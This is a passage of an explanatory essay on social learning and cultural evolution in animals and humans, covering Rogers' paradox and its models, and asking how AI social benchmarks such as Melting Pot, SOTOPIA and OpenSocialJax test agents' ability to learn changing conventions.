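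Two experiments published in March 2024 challenged this idea. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it, although dozens of balls lay nearby. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Fourteen others learned the skill, all after watching another chimpanzee do it successfully, but many that watched often never learned it.

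In the other experiment, described in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. No bee in three untrained colonies opened a box in 12 or 24 days of trials. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first push as well. Yet 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

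In both studies, animals learned a technique from others that they had failed to invent in the time available. But the chimpanzees had only three months, a short part of their lives, and the experimenters designed the techniques and trained the first animals. Neither experiment showed animals building on what they had copied, so neither demonstrates cumulative culture.

The best evidence for cultural accumulation in wild apes is indirect. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024) compares genetic traces of migration with the techniques that different chimpanzee populations use, and finds a few cases where one technique seems to have built on another. Few old tools survive to confirm this history, because chimpanzees' sticks and stems rot. Researchers have observed accumulation more directly in bighorn sheep. According to *The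 growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, sheep that people had moved to new areas did not migrate at first, but over decades they travelled further and got better at reaching fresh grass at the right time.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, therefore argue that other animals also have cumulative change and faithful copying, but that only human culture can keep producing new things without reaching a limit. This is close to Oudeyer's "open-ended growth of complexity". Premise 2 survives in this form however the debate about chimpanzees is settled, because nobody disputes that human culture has accumulated vastly more. People also have more individuals to copy. Men in two foraging societies, the Hadza and the Ache, see about 300 other men make tools in a lifetime, whereas a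 male chimpanzee interacts with about 20 other males.

### Imitation as something people learn

The toddlers in Herrmann's study had lived among people for two and a half years, so their social skills might have come from evolution, upbringing or both. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks such skills come mostly from upbringing. In her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that imitation and mind-reading (working out what others think and want) are products of culture, just like the skills people learn through them.

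Heyes takes reading as her model. Practised readers have brain areas that specialise in written words, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for an inborn reading mechanism to have evolved. Each child develops one by learning from parents and teachers. Heyes thinks imitation develops in much the same way. To copy a raised eyebrow, a baby has to connect how the movement looks with how it feels, and adults help by copying the baby's expressions. In her account, the inherited differences between humans and other apes are more modest, such as a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and stronger general abilities to learn and to control impulses.

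Some of the evidence fits Heyes's view. Kalan and Tennie report that trainers have taught captive chimpanzees to imitate on command, and that brain scans before and after the training showed structural changes that matched their improvement. Newborn babies that copied facial expressions would be a problem for Heyes. Early experiments seemed to show that they did, but in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants and found no sign of it. However, chimpanzees raised as humans have not developed anything like a human mind. Heyes can accept this because she allows that the two species have different starting points. Researchers still disagree about whether the human starting point includes mechanisms that evolved specifically for imitation and mind-reading, as Tomasello and others believe.

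This affects what a builder should put in a human-like machine. If Tomasello is right, human children begin with special equipment for learning from people, and a builder may have to design something equivalent or find a way for training to produce it. If Heyes is right, the builder could start with a strong general learner that pays attention to people, and then concentrate on its social environment. Others in that environment would need to do what parents do, such as copying the learner, taking turns with it and talking about what people want. Omitting these interactions would then be as serious a mistake as omitting a component of the machine.

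### Was it change that mattered?

The Arctic cases are strong evidence that people depend on knowledge they couldn't invent alone, but they aren't evidence that minds adapted to constant change. A young Netsilik hunter needed roughly the skills his grandfather had used. Boyd and colleagues themselves expect heavy reliance on copying to evolve only where the environment is not too variable. Premise 3 is about a talent for keeping up with new rules, which is different from a talent for absorbing a large stock of old knowledge.

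The archaeological record poses a problem for premise 3. People made broadly similar stone handaxes for more than a million years, while their brains grew considerably. A child in that period would have used much the same tools as her great-great-grandparents. Her social world may have been less stable, since alliances and quarrels can change within a season, but these leave no archaeological trace. An unstable climate could also have favoured flexible minds before culture was changing quickly.

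The evidence that culture shaped human bodies is better than the evidence that it shaped human minds. Human guts are short, which leaves more energy for a large brain but means that people need rich food, much of it cooked or otherwise processed. It is reasonable to think that culture shaped minds too. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced human skills for learning from others are a result of stronger selection for passing on culture, as well as a cause of culture. But this is a reconstruction of the past, and Heyes's account would explain many of the same skills with much less genetic change.

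The other half of premise 3, that people keep changing the world they live in, is well documented for recent times. About 300 years ago, the American sweet potato reached the highlands of New Guinea. It grew above the altitude where malaria was common, and the numbers of people and pigs rose sharply. A large exchange economy gradually developed, organised by ambitious men. Children born there afterwards had to learn who owed pigs to whom, as well as how to grow the new crop. They evidently learned both, whether or not their ancestors had evolved to cope with such change.

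## When does a changing environment favour learning from others?

Oudeyer describes the human social world as constantly changing but doesn't say how fast, and the speed affects whether learning from others is useful. If nothing changes, genes can supply the right behaviour and there is little reason to learn, but if everything changes too fast, what older people know is already out of date. Since the 1980s, biologists and anthropologists have used mathematical models to work out when learning from others is beneficial. In one of the earliest models, copying can spread through most of a population without making anybody better off.

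### Slow, moderate and fast change

According to *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*, most models predict that genetic inheritance works best where conditions vary little, learning from others where they vary moderately, and individual trial and error where they vary a great deal.

Learning takes time and leads to mistakes, so in a world that never changes, an animal born knowing what to eat will do better than one that has to find out. When conditions change every few generations, genes may adapt too slowly, but the older generation's habits are usually still worth copying. When conditions change faster than that, those habits are often useless by the time anyone copies them.

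Aoki and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, reviewed three decades of theory and found that rapid change and frequent migration both favour individual learning over copying people at random. Migration has this effect because the person a learner copies may have learned somewhere else.

The pattern of change matters as well as its speed. *Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity* compares 15 learning strategies in simulated environments. Individual learning has the advantage when variation is large and equally strong over short and long periods. This year's conditions then don't help predict next year's, so copying what others learned last year doesn't help.

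All three regimes can apply to one person at once. Babies are born able to suck. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, illustrates the other two regimes with the Aché, foragers in eastern Paraguay. The available foods may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to what to look for, so the Aché should rely on their own judgement. Hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and don't go out of date quickly, so they should learn these from others.

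### Rogers's model

Rogers wrote during a dispute about sociobiology, which explains social behaviour by natural selection. Many people assumed that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, culture must make people fitter on average. He tested this assumption on an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, which has a very rudimentary culture. The version below uses a fishing village and slightly simpler rules but leads to the same formula.

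In each generation, the fish gather in one of many bays. Every villager has a baseline fitness of 1, where fitness means roughly the number of children a person can expect to raise. Fishing in the right bay adds b to fitness. Some villagers search for the fish themselves, which always works but lowers their fitness by c. The others, a share q of the village, copy the choice of bay of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, with no loss of fitness. Between generations, the fish move with probability u to a bay where nobody has been fishing. Children inherit their parents' way of learning.

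A copier is right if the fish have stayed put and the person she copies was right. With probability 1 − q that person was a searcher, who was certainly right. With probability q he was another copier, who was right with probability p. In the long run, p settles at the level where

p = (1 − u) × [(1 − q) + qp].

Solving this for p gives

p = (1 − u)(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − u)q).

Suppose b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.1, so the fish move about once in ten generations. A searcher's fitness is always 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a copier's is 1 + p on average.

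| Share who copy (q) | Chance that a copier is right (p) | Copier's fitness | Searcher's fitness | Village average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost nobody | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5/9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.71 |
| 5/6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| almost everybody | almost 0 | almost 1 | 1.6 | almost 1 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they could copy has searched. They have more children than the searchers, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may go back to a search many generations earlier. The village as a whole does best when five-ninths of its people copy, but copying continues to spread because copiers still have more children than searchers. It stops spreading when five-sixths of the people copy, and everyone's fitness is then 1.6, the same as if nobody had ever copied.

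Researchers call this result Rogers' paradox. Boyd and colleagues explain it as free riding and compare copying to cheating on a test, which gets a student the same mark without studying but adds nothing to what the class knows.

If u is 0.4 or more, copying never spreads. Even the first copier, surrounded by searchers, is right with a probability of only 1 − u, so her fitness is at most 1.6. In general, copying can spread only if u is less than c/b, so no single speed of change is too fast for copying in every case. If searching reduced fitness by 0.8 instead of 0.4, copying could spread even if the fish moved in three generations out of four. Copying can spread under faster change when something is harder to work out alone. This helps Oudeyer's case, because few people could work out a language or long division by themselves.

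The averages in the table hide large swings. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates 10,000 agents in a similar world, except that individual learners find the right behaviour only half the time. The population's average fitness repeatedly rises above and falls below the level it would have without copying. *Social learning and memory* describes the same pattern in another simulation, where the population does well in stable periods but its benefits drop severely at every change because its members are copying outdated information.

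Rogers still thought that culture had plainly helped people to colonise new habitats, and that his model must have left out something that explains how. For example, his copiers don't choose whom to copy, and nobody improves what they have copied.

### How copying can help everyone

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying raises a population's average fitness only if it makes the population better at producing useful information. They suggest this can happen when people learn selectively, accumulate small improvements, or copy successful people.

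A selective learner works things out for herself when that is easy and copies others when it isn't. For example, a hunter who happens to see a wounded bear leave a particular kind of track can easily learn what the track means, and hunters who weren't there can copy him. An animal that can't copy has to learn from whatever evidence it comes across, however poor. In Boyd and colleagues' models, selective learning allows natural selection to produce a population in which most people copy most of the time and average fitness is higher than it would be without copying.

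*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) models a different kind of selectivity, in which "critical social learners" copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour doesn't work. In the fishing village, they would go to the bay their elders used and search only if the nets came up empty. If everyone does this, they all end up in the right bay in every generation. In nine generations out of ten the fish haven't moved, so copying works and fitness is 2. In the tenth, everyone has to search and fitness is 1.6. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.96, well above Rogers's 1.6.

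That figure assumes that checking doesn't reduce a villager's payoff. If it does, everyone averages 1.96 minus the reduction. A villager who copied without checking would be right nine times out of ten and average 1.9, so free riding returns once the reduction exceeds 0.06. With a reduction of 0.1, about 44% of the village would end up copying without checking, and everyone would average about 1.83. With a reduction of 0.24 or more, the whole gain disappears and the average returns to 1.6.

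People notice an empty net much more easily than a little cyanide left in manioc. Critical social learning therefore works best for knowledge that people can test quickly, but much of the traditional knowledge that is hardest to reinvent cannot be tested quickly.

When checking takes little effort, though, critical social learning copes with much faster change than plain copying does. If checking took no effort, villagers who used this strategy would do better than searchers unless the fish moved every generation. Enquist and colleagues reached a more cautious general conclusion, that the strategy competes well with others unless copying is very inaccurate, change is very fast or copying takes much more effort than learning alone.

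Copying also lets people build on small improvements. Rogers's model leaves this out, because information in it can only go out of date. According to Boyd and colleagues, a small random change to a reasonably good bow has roughly an even chance of improving it, while a large one usually makes it worse. Someone who has copied a good bow can therefore tinker with it and pass on the result, whereas without copying, each person has to start from scratch and any improvements are lost when she dies.

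Copying successful people works even when nobody knows why they succeed. An archer who copies everything about the best bow in the village will copy some features that make no difference, but her new bow will still tend to be better than her old one. If she combines one bowmaker's design with another's way of attaching the sinew, she may make the best bow yet without inventing anything.

In the fishing village, copiers who could always identify someone who had been right would average 1.9, and they would do better than searchers no matter how common copiers became. The village could eventually run out of searchers, and the next time the fish moved, nobody would find them.

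### Evolving learners on a computer

Rogers decided in advance which kinds of learner could exist. In more recent simulations, researchers let the ability to learn evolve. The results mostly support the three regimes but also show that the speed of change is only part of the explanation.

In *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022) simulated organisms in up to 100 neighbouring niches with slightly different climates. Each organism inherited a preferred climate, a mutation rate and a degree of plasticity, which here means tolerance of other climates. More plastic organisms could survive in more climates but did less well in their preferred one.

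In the model, plasticity almost vanished when the climate was constant and there was only one niche. When there were many poor niches and organisms competed only within their own, plasticity persisted even in a constant climate, because a tolerant organism could breed in several places. Variety across space thus partly substituted for change over time in maintaining plasticity. When the climate rose and fell regularly, populations survived small swings at any speed, but survived medium swings only if the climate changed slowly. Fast, large swings wiped them out. The organisms could not learn from one another, so these results concern flexibility in general, not social learning specifically.

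In *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, Chisausky, Daras and colleagues (2025) simulated foragers whose small neural networks judged food by cues such as colour or smell. The cues that indicated good food changed over the generations. A young forager could learn alone or with guidance from an older forager, whose preferences determined which food the young one tried. The young one still found out for itself how good the food was. In the most stable environment, every population lost the ability to learn. In the least stable, most populations learned only individually. In between, many evolved a mixture of individual learning and guidance.

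Chisausky and colleagues also tried instruction, in which the young forager adopted the older one's estimate of the food without tasting it. Selection removed instruction in every environment they tried. It still didn't survive when learners favoured successful teachers, or when it was ten times as fast as individual learning. It lasted only in some of the populations where foragers could evolve to take instruction first and taste for themselves afterwards. This combination is close to Enquist and colleagues' strategy, and here it evolved in a model that had not included it from the start.

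In *The forces at hand*, Le (2026) asked whether learning from others creates selection for flexible minds or only reduces the disadvantage of being flexible. Each simulated individual has 20 genes. Each gene is either fixed at 0 or 1, or left open for the individual to guess during its lifetime. An individual does well only if all 20 values match a target, and does better the sooner they match. Learning from others biases its guesses towards the values that successful members of the previous generation had.

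When the target never changed, selection worked against open genes in all 132 runs. Learning from others greatly reduced this handicap, by a factor of about 25 in one comparison, but never made open genes an advantage. Selection began to favour open genes when the target changed often enough, and less change was needed when individuals learned more from others. Without learning from others, three-quarters of populations lost the target permanently even when it changed only once in 200 generations on average.

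Le therefore calls social learning "permissive, not instructive". Change makes flexibility useful, and learning from others lets a population withstand the disadvantages of flexibility long enough to benefit from it. This is compatible with Oudeyer's view that human minds adapted to a changing world, but it gives culture a supporting role. Le acknowledges that the result may depend on the all-or-nothing task, in which matching 19 values out of 20 scores no higher than matching none.

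In the same model, populations could also discover something new by copying if they drew on several successful individuals. Populations that learned only by copying a single parent never found the target in 12 runs, but those that learned only by copying five individuals from the most successful tenth found it in 10 of 12. The groups of five differed from one generation to the next, and this variety provided some of the exploration. Even so, these populations had an average fitness of 16.8, compared with 19.7 for populations that learned only individually.

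### When other people are the environment

Rogers warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because the success of such behaviour usually depends on what other people are doing. This is a serious limitation for Oudeyer's argument, since he describes the human niche as consisting largely of other people.

Learning from others probably remains worthwhile for conventions, such as the rules of a playground game, even when they change at speeds that would make it useless for finding fish. The fish are in a particular bay whatever the villagers believe, but the rules of the game are whatever the children there currently play by. A girl who has just joined the school can't discover them by experimenting alone, and if she copies the children in front of her, her information can hardly be out of date. If the rules change fast, she has a reason to copy her classmates rather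 than her parents, but not to stop copying.

Most of these models also leave out the feedback loop in premise 3, in which people's inventions change the world that the next generation must adapt to. In Rogers's and Le's models, what the population learns cannot affect how fast the environment changes. Le suggests that a culture that altered its environment might provide both a reason to be flexible and the means, and proposes testing this next. Until someone does, the theory supports the claim that a changing world can favour flexible learners, but offers little evidence for or against Oudeyer's more distinctive claim that culture drives the process.

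### Choosing how an artificial world changes

Anyone who builds a world for artificial agents also determines how it changes, deliberately or not. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier call the rate of change an important "hyper-parameter", a setting that researchers choose before training begins. They recommend enough change between generations to reward adaptability, but enough continuity to keep innate behaviours useful. Agents can succeed with fixed habits if the world never changes, but they have no reason to learn from more experienced agents if it changes completely between generations.

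A single rate of change would be a poor imitation of human life, where grammar changes over centuries, slang over years and friendships sometimes within a week. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* lists three other sources of uncertainty that also need to be set: how many options a learner has, how ambiguous their payoffs are, and how long the learner effectively lives. If every mistake were immediately obvious, checking would be unrealistically easy.

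The builder also has to make sure that some agents learn directly from the environment. Agents that only copy others at random add nothing to what the group knows, however well they do individually. The same problem arises when people learn from a machine that has learned from people. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added to Rogers's model an AI system that learned from the whole population at once and that anyone could consult without penalty. In the long run, the population understood its world no better than if everyone had learned alone.

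Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Withholding the AI when people would do better to learn for themselves greatly reduced their reliance on it but didn't improve what the population knew. Letting people see the AI's answer before deciding whether to work the problem out themselves helped, though less when the world changed very fast. When consulting the AI made people worse at learning for themselves, the population knew less than it otherwise would have, unless people could also learn from one another.

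They also varied how often the AI updated its knowledge. Updating too rarely left the population worse off, but above a certain frequency, more updates made little difference. That frequency depended on how fast the world changed. This gives some support to the idea that makers could keep a machine current by retraining it, provided they do so often enough for how fast its environment changes.

An AI that also learned directly from the world could substantially raise the population's knowledge if it learned using few resources and was usually right. If it was often wrong, it could leave people knowing less than before, unless they already routinely checked its answers.

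## What was missing from AI research?

According to premise 5, AI researchers had overlooked the changing social world in both their theories and their experiments. Oudeyer made this criticism in 2021, and AI has changed a great deal since then, so the criticism could be out of date by December 2026 even if it was fair at the time.

### Forgotten ideas and a missing loop

On theory, Oudeyer complained that machine learning researchers had ignored work combining computer models with developmental psychology and neuroscience, and were slowly rediscovering it. The interview by Eppe and Oudeyer gives the example of lifelong learning, which machine learning researchers then regarded as a frontier. Developmental roboticists had already studied it for more than two decades, including learning from other people. Oudeyer also noted that infants can guess what someone is trying to do, and offer to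 help, before they have mastered language. Many researchers were trying to give machines adult-like language, but in his view very few were working on these earlier social skills.

AI had borrowed from cognitive science for decades, as Oudeyer himself said in the interview, for example in giving programs several kinds of memory, so "ignored" is too strong. A year earlier, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier had written that ideas from developmental science, such as intrinsic motivation (a learner's own drive to explore), had already influenced AI significantly. They even thought that the field was approaching a consensus on something like premise 1, that an intelligence is only as general as its environment requires. But they found that researchers in reinforcement learning rarely considered how human abilities had evolved, and that those who borrowed from ecology or psychology lacked an overall picture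 of how these ideas fitted together.

Their framework tries to supply that picture from human behavioural ecology, a field that studies how human behaviour responds to the environment. It describes a loop:

1. An unstable climate makes food and predators hard to predict.
2. Individuals adapt, by evolving over generations and by learning within a lifetime. Scarcity and danger also change how much the members of a group cooperate or compete.
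3. Adaptable individuals in cooperating groups develop tools, language, norms and institutions.
4. These change the environment, and so the problems that the next generation has to solve. Better spears leave less game, for instance, and a new marriage rule is one more thing to learn.

Step 4 is the feedback in Oudeyer's premise 3, except that here culture may remove some kinds of change as well as add others. Tool use varies with environmental risks in societies that gather their food, but with group size in societies that produce it. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier mention the conjecture that a larger stock of culture protects people from an unstable environment. For example, a village with a granary has less to fear from a bad harvest.

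Reinforcement learning already had counterparts to parts of the loop. In meta-reinforcement learning, an outer process, comparable to evolution, adjusts the settings of an inner process that learns each task. Agents that train together can also create increasingly hard problems for one another. In hide-and-seek, for example, hiders and seekers each have to respond to the other side's new strategies.

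The framework also points to gaps in the research. Most experiments on cooperation used social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by cheating. According to one hypothesis from anthropology, human cooperation instead began in situations like a stag hunt, where hunters catch large game only if they work together and nobody gains by leaving early. Researchers had also watched agents develop signals and norms, but had done little to let those inventions change the world that agents then had to learn. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggested that this cultural feedback might generate better training problems than the simpler kinds of feedback already studied. The framework consists of hypotheses, some of them disputed, and the paper doesn't test it. But it is more specific about what was missing than Oudeyer's general complaint.

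### The benchmarks of 2021

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which researchers compare their systems. Evidence from 2021 mostly supports Oudeyer's claim that very few benchmarks in deep reinforcement learning involved complex social problems. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) cites six test suites for a single agent but says that no broadly accepted suite existed for several agents. The best-known suites used Atari games and simulated bodies that had to learn to balance or walk. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023), which Oudeyer co-wrote, also describes much of the research as navigation and object handling "excised of any social dimension".

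There were exceptions. By 2021 researchers had trained agents to play Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek, cook together in a simulated kitchen, and share resources that they could use up. Some had tested their agents against unfamiliar opponents, though mainly in competitive games.

Roboticists had started much earlier. Around 2000 they were building robots that could imitate people, and they went on to study joint attention, in which two individuals knowingly attend to the same thing. In Luc Steels's language games, one robot said a word for an object in view and another guessed which object it meant. Both then adjusted their vocabularies, and over many rounds the group settled on shared words that no programmer had supplied. Conventions changed during these experiments, which is still unusual in a benchmark.

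Oudeyer knew this work and cited some of it, so he was criticizing mainstream machine learning for developing without it. That criticism was fair for the standard benchmarks of the time.

### Games with strangers

Leibo and his colleagues at DeepMind built Melting Pot to fill the gap. Agents first practise a game together for as long as their designers like. Testers then put them into the same game with players they have never met. The first version had 21 games and about 85 of these test scenarios. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. In Pure Coordination, two players who meet earn a reward only if they have chosen the same colour, and all the colours are equally good. A newcomer has to notice which colour the locals use, like the girl who changes schools and has to work out the new playground's rules.

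Agents often did well in training but badly with strangers. Those trained to maximise the whole group's reward learned to cooperate with one another, but selfish strangers could easily exploit them. Yet only agents trained this way learned to play Clean Up much better than chance. No agent learned the cooking games at all. The best possible score was roughly that of a program trained on the test itself, so the results don't show how people would have done.

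*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the assumption that agents already know the game and only the other players are new. It also fixes the other players' habits before the test. These players may react to a newcomer, for instance by cleaning only when others clean, but a community that has learned to prefer red will not switch to blue during the test.

The Concordia Contest applied this approach to language instead of moving images. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, extend Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to require that an agent do well with a wide range of partners as well as in a wide range of environments. Other people are therefore part of the theory as well as the test. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, which haggled over fruit, organised strikes and agreed on which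 pub to visit, sometimes after one had closed unexpectedly.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Agents did worse when a scenario called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But every agent had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how the best models of 2026 would perform.

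*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents in Clean Up and an orchard-harvesting game, with some of the rules hidden. To clean the river, an agent must pick up the right two tools in the right order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs each have a different cleaning effect, and these effects can be assigned in 57,657,600 ways. Each episode uses one assignment for five rounds. The agents can't talk to one another, but they can watch what others do and keep notes between rounds.

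Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. Almost every model earned more in the second round of the river game than in the first, but as the rounds went on, fewer agents did most of the cleaning, because the others noticed that the river stayed clean without them. In the orchard, where apples regrow only if enough are left nearby, every team ate the last apple before the end of the round. Teams of Claude agents made the orchard last much longer by waiting for regrowth, but from the third round almost all of them concluded that restraint didn't benefit them.

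Guo and colleagues then mixed five different models. Claude noticed that others had stopped cleaning but kept cleaning itself, which kept the apples growing but greatly reduced its own harvest. In the orchard it stopped holding back and wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." This was sensible given how the other models were playing, but as the models adapted to one another, the result was bad for all of them. The study compared the models with a scripted player that ate as fast as it could, which is a low standard, and each model played only three episodes of each game. People also overfish, so the empty orchard doesn't show that the models cooperate worse than people do.

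### Following a pointing finger

The SocialAI School is closer to what Oudeyer had asked for, because Kovač and colleagues based it on experiments with young children. They were more interested in how an agent might enter an existing culture than in how agents create one. An agent in a small grid world looks for an apple and needs help from a scripted character. The character may point to the right box, say the box's colour, or work on a task that needs two participants.

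In one experiment, an agent learned to follow pointing with five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers, and separately learned to open a door. It succeeded 95.2% of the time in training, but only 45.2% of the time when a character pointed to one of two doors, which is about the same as guessing. The agent had learned how to respond to pointing at particular objects without learning what pointing means in general.

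Another experiment repeated a study of children and apes with artificial agents. In the original study, children who had played one part in a two-person task needed fewer attempts to learn the other part, but apes did not. The agents did not benefit either. Those that had practised with a partner learned the partner's part slightly more slowly than those that had practised alone, probably because they had learned to wait.

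Kovač and colleagues also turned the grid world into text and tested language models on it. In 75% of 20 trials, GPT-4 chose the box whose colour the character had named after seeing a few worked examples. Its score fell to 55% when the examples involved other objects. These results are weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4 dates from 2023, several generations ago, and one extra success in 20 trials changes a score by five points. The reinforcement learning results are more informative about training, because they show that an agent can succeed hundreds of times with a social signal and still be unable to use it with a new object.

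### Conversations with hidden goals

SOTOPIA tests language models in role play. Two characters talk until they finish or one leaves, and each has a private goal, such as persuading the other to donate to charity. Another language model then rates them, and its ratings include a score from 0 to 10 for how far each achieved its goal. According to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), SOTOPIA has 450 tasks, of which 70 form a hard set with sharper conflicts between goals.

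On the hard set, *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports a goal score of 6.97 for GPT-4o. *SocialRL* (2026) reports an average of 7.99 across four partners for the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score depended a good deal on its partner. It was 8.77 with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 6.95 with another copy of itself. The two papers used different sets of partners, so some of the apparent progress may be due to easier partners.

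A conversation can also be rated highly without achieving anything. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 180 everyday scenarios in which each character knows something the other doesn't. Suppose Maya asks a colleague for help with tomorrow's presentation. If she can attend, she wants him to check her slides, and if she can't, he has to present. Every scenario has two versions like these, and no plan is right in both. After the conversation, each character separately records what they agreed. A program checks that the records match and that the plan works, and a language model checks that the conversation supports it.

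| Model | Goal rating (0–10) | Workable, supported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |

Luna and Sol have almost the same rating, but Sol reached a workable plan far more often. Across thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a goal rating of at least 8 failed the check. The partner may have caused some of these failures, since it was always Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the table. Even so, a judge that reads only the conversation can evidently mistake a reassuring tone for success.

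*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with people. It puts the same two characters through 40 consecutive episodes. The characters remember earlier episodes, and some situations return in a harder form. For instance, someone who has already given to one charity may be less willing to give to the next. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 became less believable and less successful over time, while human players continued to do well. Short summaries of past episodes helped the models, but they still performed significantly worse than people in scenarios that depended on the shared history. The experiment shows a weakness that single conversations would have missed, but the models tested are out of date, and it does not show whether the models of late 2026 still have that weakness.

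### Do language models understand false beliefs?

Psychologists often test theory of mind, or mind-reading, with a story in which Sam puts chocolate in one cupboard and leaves, and Anna moves it to another. To say correctly where Sam will look first, a child has to keep Sam's belief separate from the facts.

Language models began to pass such tests in the early 2020s. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman objected that small changes to the stories made the models fail. If the cupboards have transparent doors, for example, Sam can see where the chocolate is and will go to it, but models that had seemed to understand false beliefs often answered as if the doors were opaque. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that changes like this sharply reduced the scores of earlier models. Those models may have recognised a familiar kind of story instead of following what the characters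 could see.

This objection is weaker now. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links greater robustness to reasoning, which newer models do at length before they answer. Another 2026 paper reports that language models match human adults on higher-order questions, such as what Anna thinks Sam believes about her. But models still do worse than people on some tests. In one test described in the survey, models play characters and put their thoughts into words before they speak. Even strong models did worse than people on this test, particularly on false beliefs.

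*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) attributes the models' success to a general mechanism for detecting divergence, not one specific to minds. If that mechanism gives the right answers, it would serve a machine in the human niche well, even though some readers will take its generality as evidence that models lack a real theory of mind. Heyes argues that children also build their mind-reading largely out of general abilities. The practical worry is whether the mechanism works outside short stories.

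A model can also know what someone believes but fail to act on it. It might correctly state that a customer hasn't seen an email, then write to her as if she had. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) notes that several recent tests, including SimpleToM, therefore measure the two abilities separately. These tests fit Oudeyer's concern better, because in the interview he was impressed that infants act on their guesses about other people by helping them.

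### People and changing rules

Social tests of AI are now common, so the broadest form of Oudeyer's criticism is out of date. Two important things are still scarce in these tests, and the first is human participants. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) searched 113 works about AI systems that model others for experiments in which a system or experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared the response with a forecast. Only two works did this in their main evaluation, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots, and none of the 25 works on language models did it in any experiment. Jiang and Wang may have missed some studies, since they found these two only in a late, targeted search.

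Recorded conversations are not a good substitute. Negotiators may make concessions when they already expect a deal, so a model trained on transcripts could learn that concessions lead to agreement even where a concession would achieve nothing. Jiang and Wang propose testing the model by choosing at random whether to offer a person a concession or repeat the offer with a reason, then checking whether the model had predicted the reply.

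Second, the rules and conventions themselves rarely change. In most of these tests, the agent has to work out some hidden fact about its situation, but that fact stays the same until the test ends.

| Test | What the agent has to work out | What changes during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | how strangers behave | strangers' moves, but not their underlying habits |
| OpenSocialJax | hidden rules about tools or apples | other agents' strategies |
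| SocialAI School | what a gesture or word refers to | the scripted character's moves |
| Kang and colleagues' scenarios | the other person's private limits | what the two have told each other |
| LIFELONG-SOTOPIA | how past dealings affect the present | goals, situations and shared history |

OpenSocialJax and LIFELONG-SOTOPIA come closest to Oudeyer's description. In the first, a habit of leaving the cleaning to others can spread during the test, and in the second, a relationship develops. But neither starts with a convention that everyone follows and the group later replaces, such as a form of greeting or a rule about whose turn it is. Designers have a good reason to avoid changing conventions. A benchmark is useful because every system takes the same test, which is hard to arrange if each system can influence how the rules develop.

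But a modest version would be easy to build. Halfway through Pure Coordination, the designers could replace the players who prefer red with players who prefer blue, without telling the newcomer. They could then count how many meetings the newcomer needs to switch to blue, and run the same test on people.

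## Have language models reached human abilities without a human upbringing?

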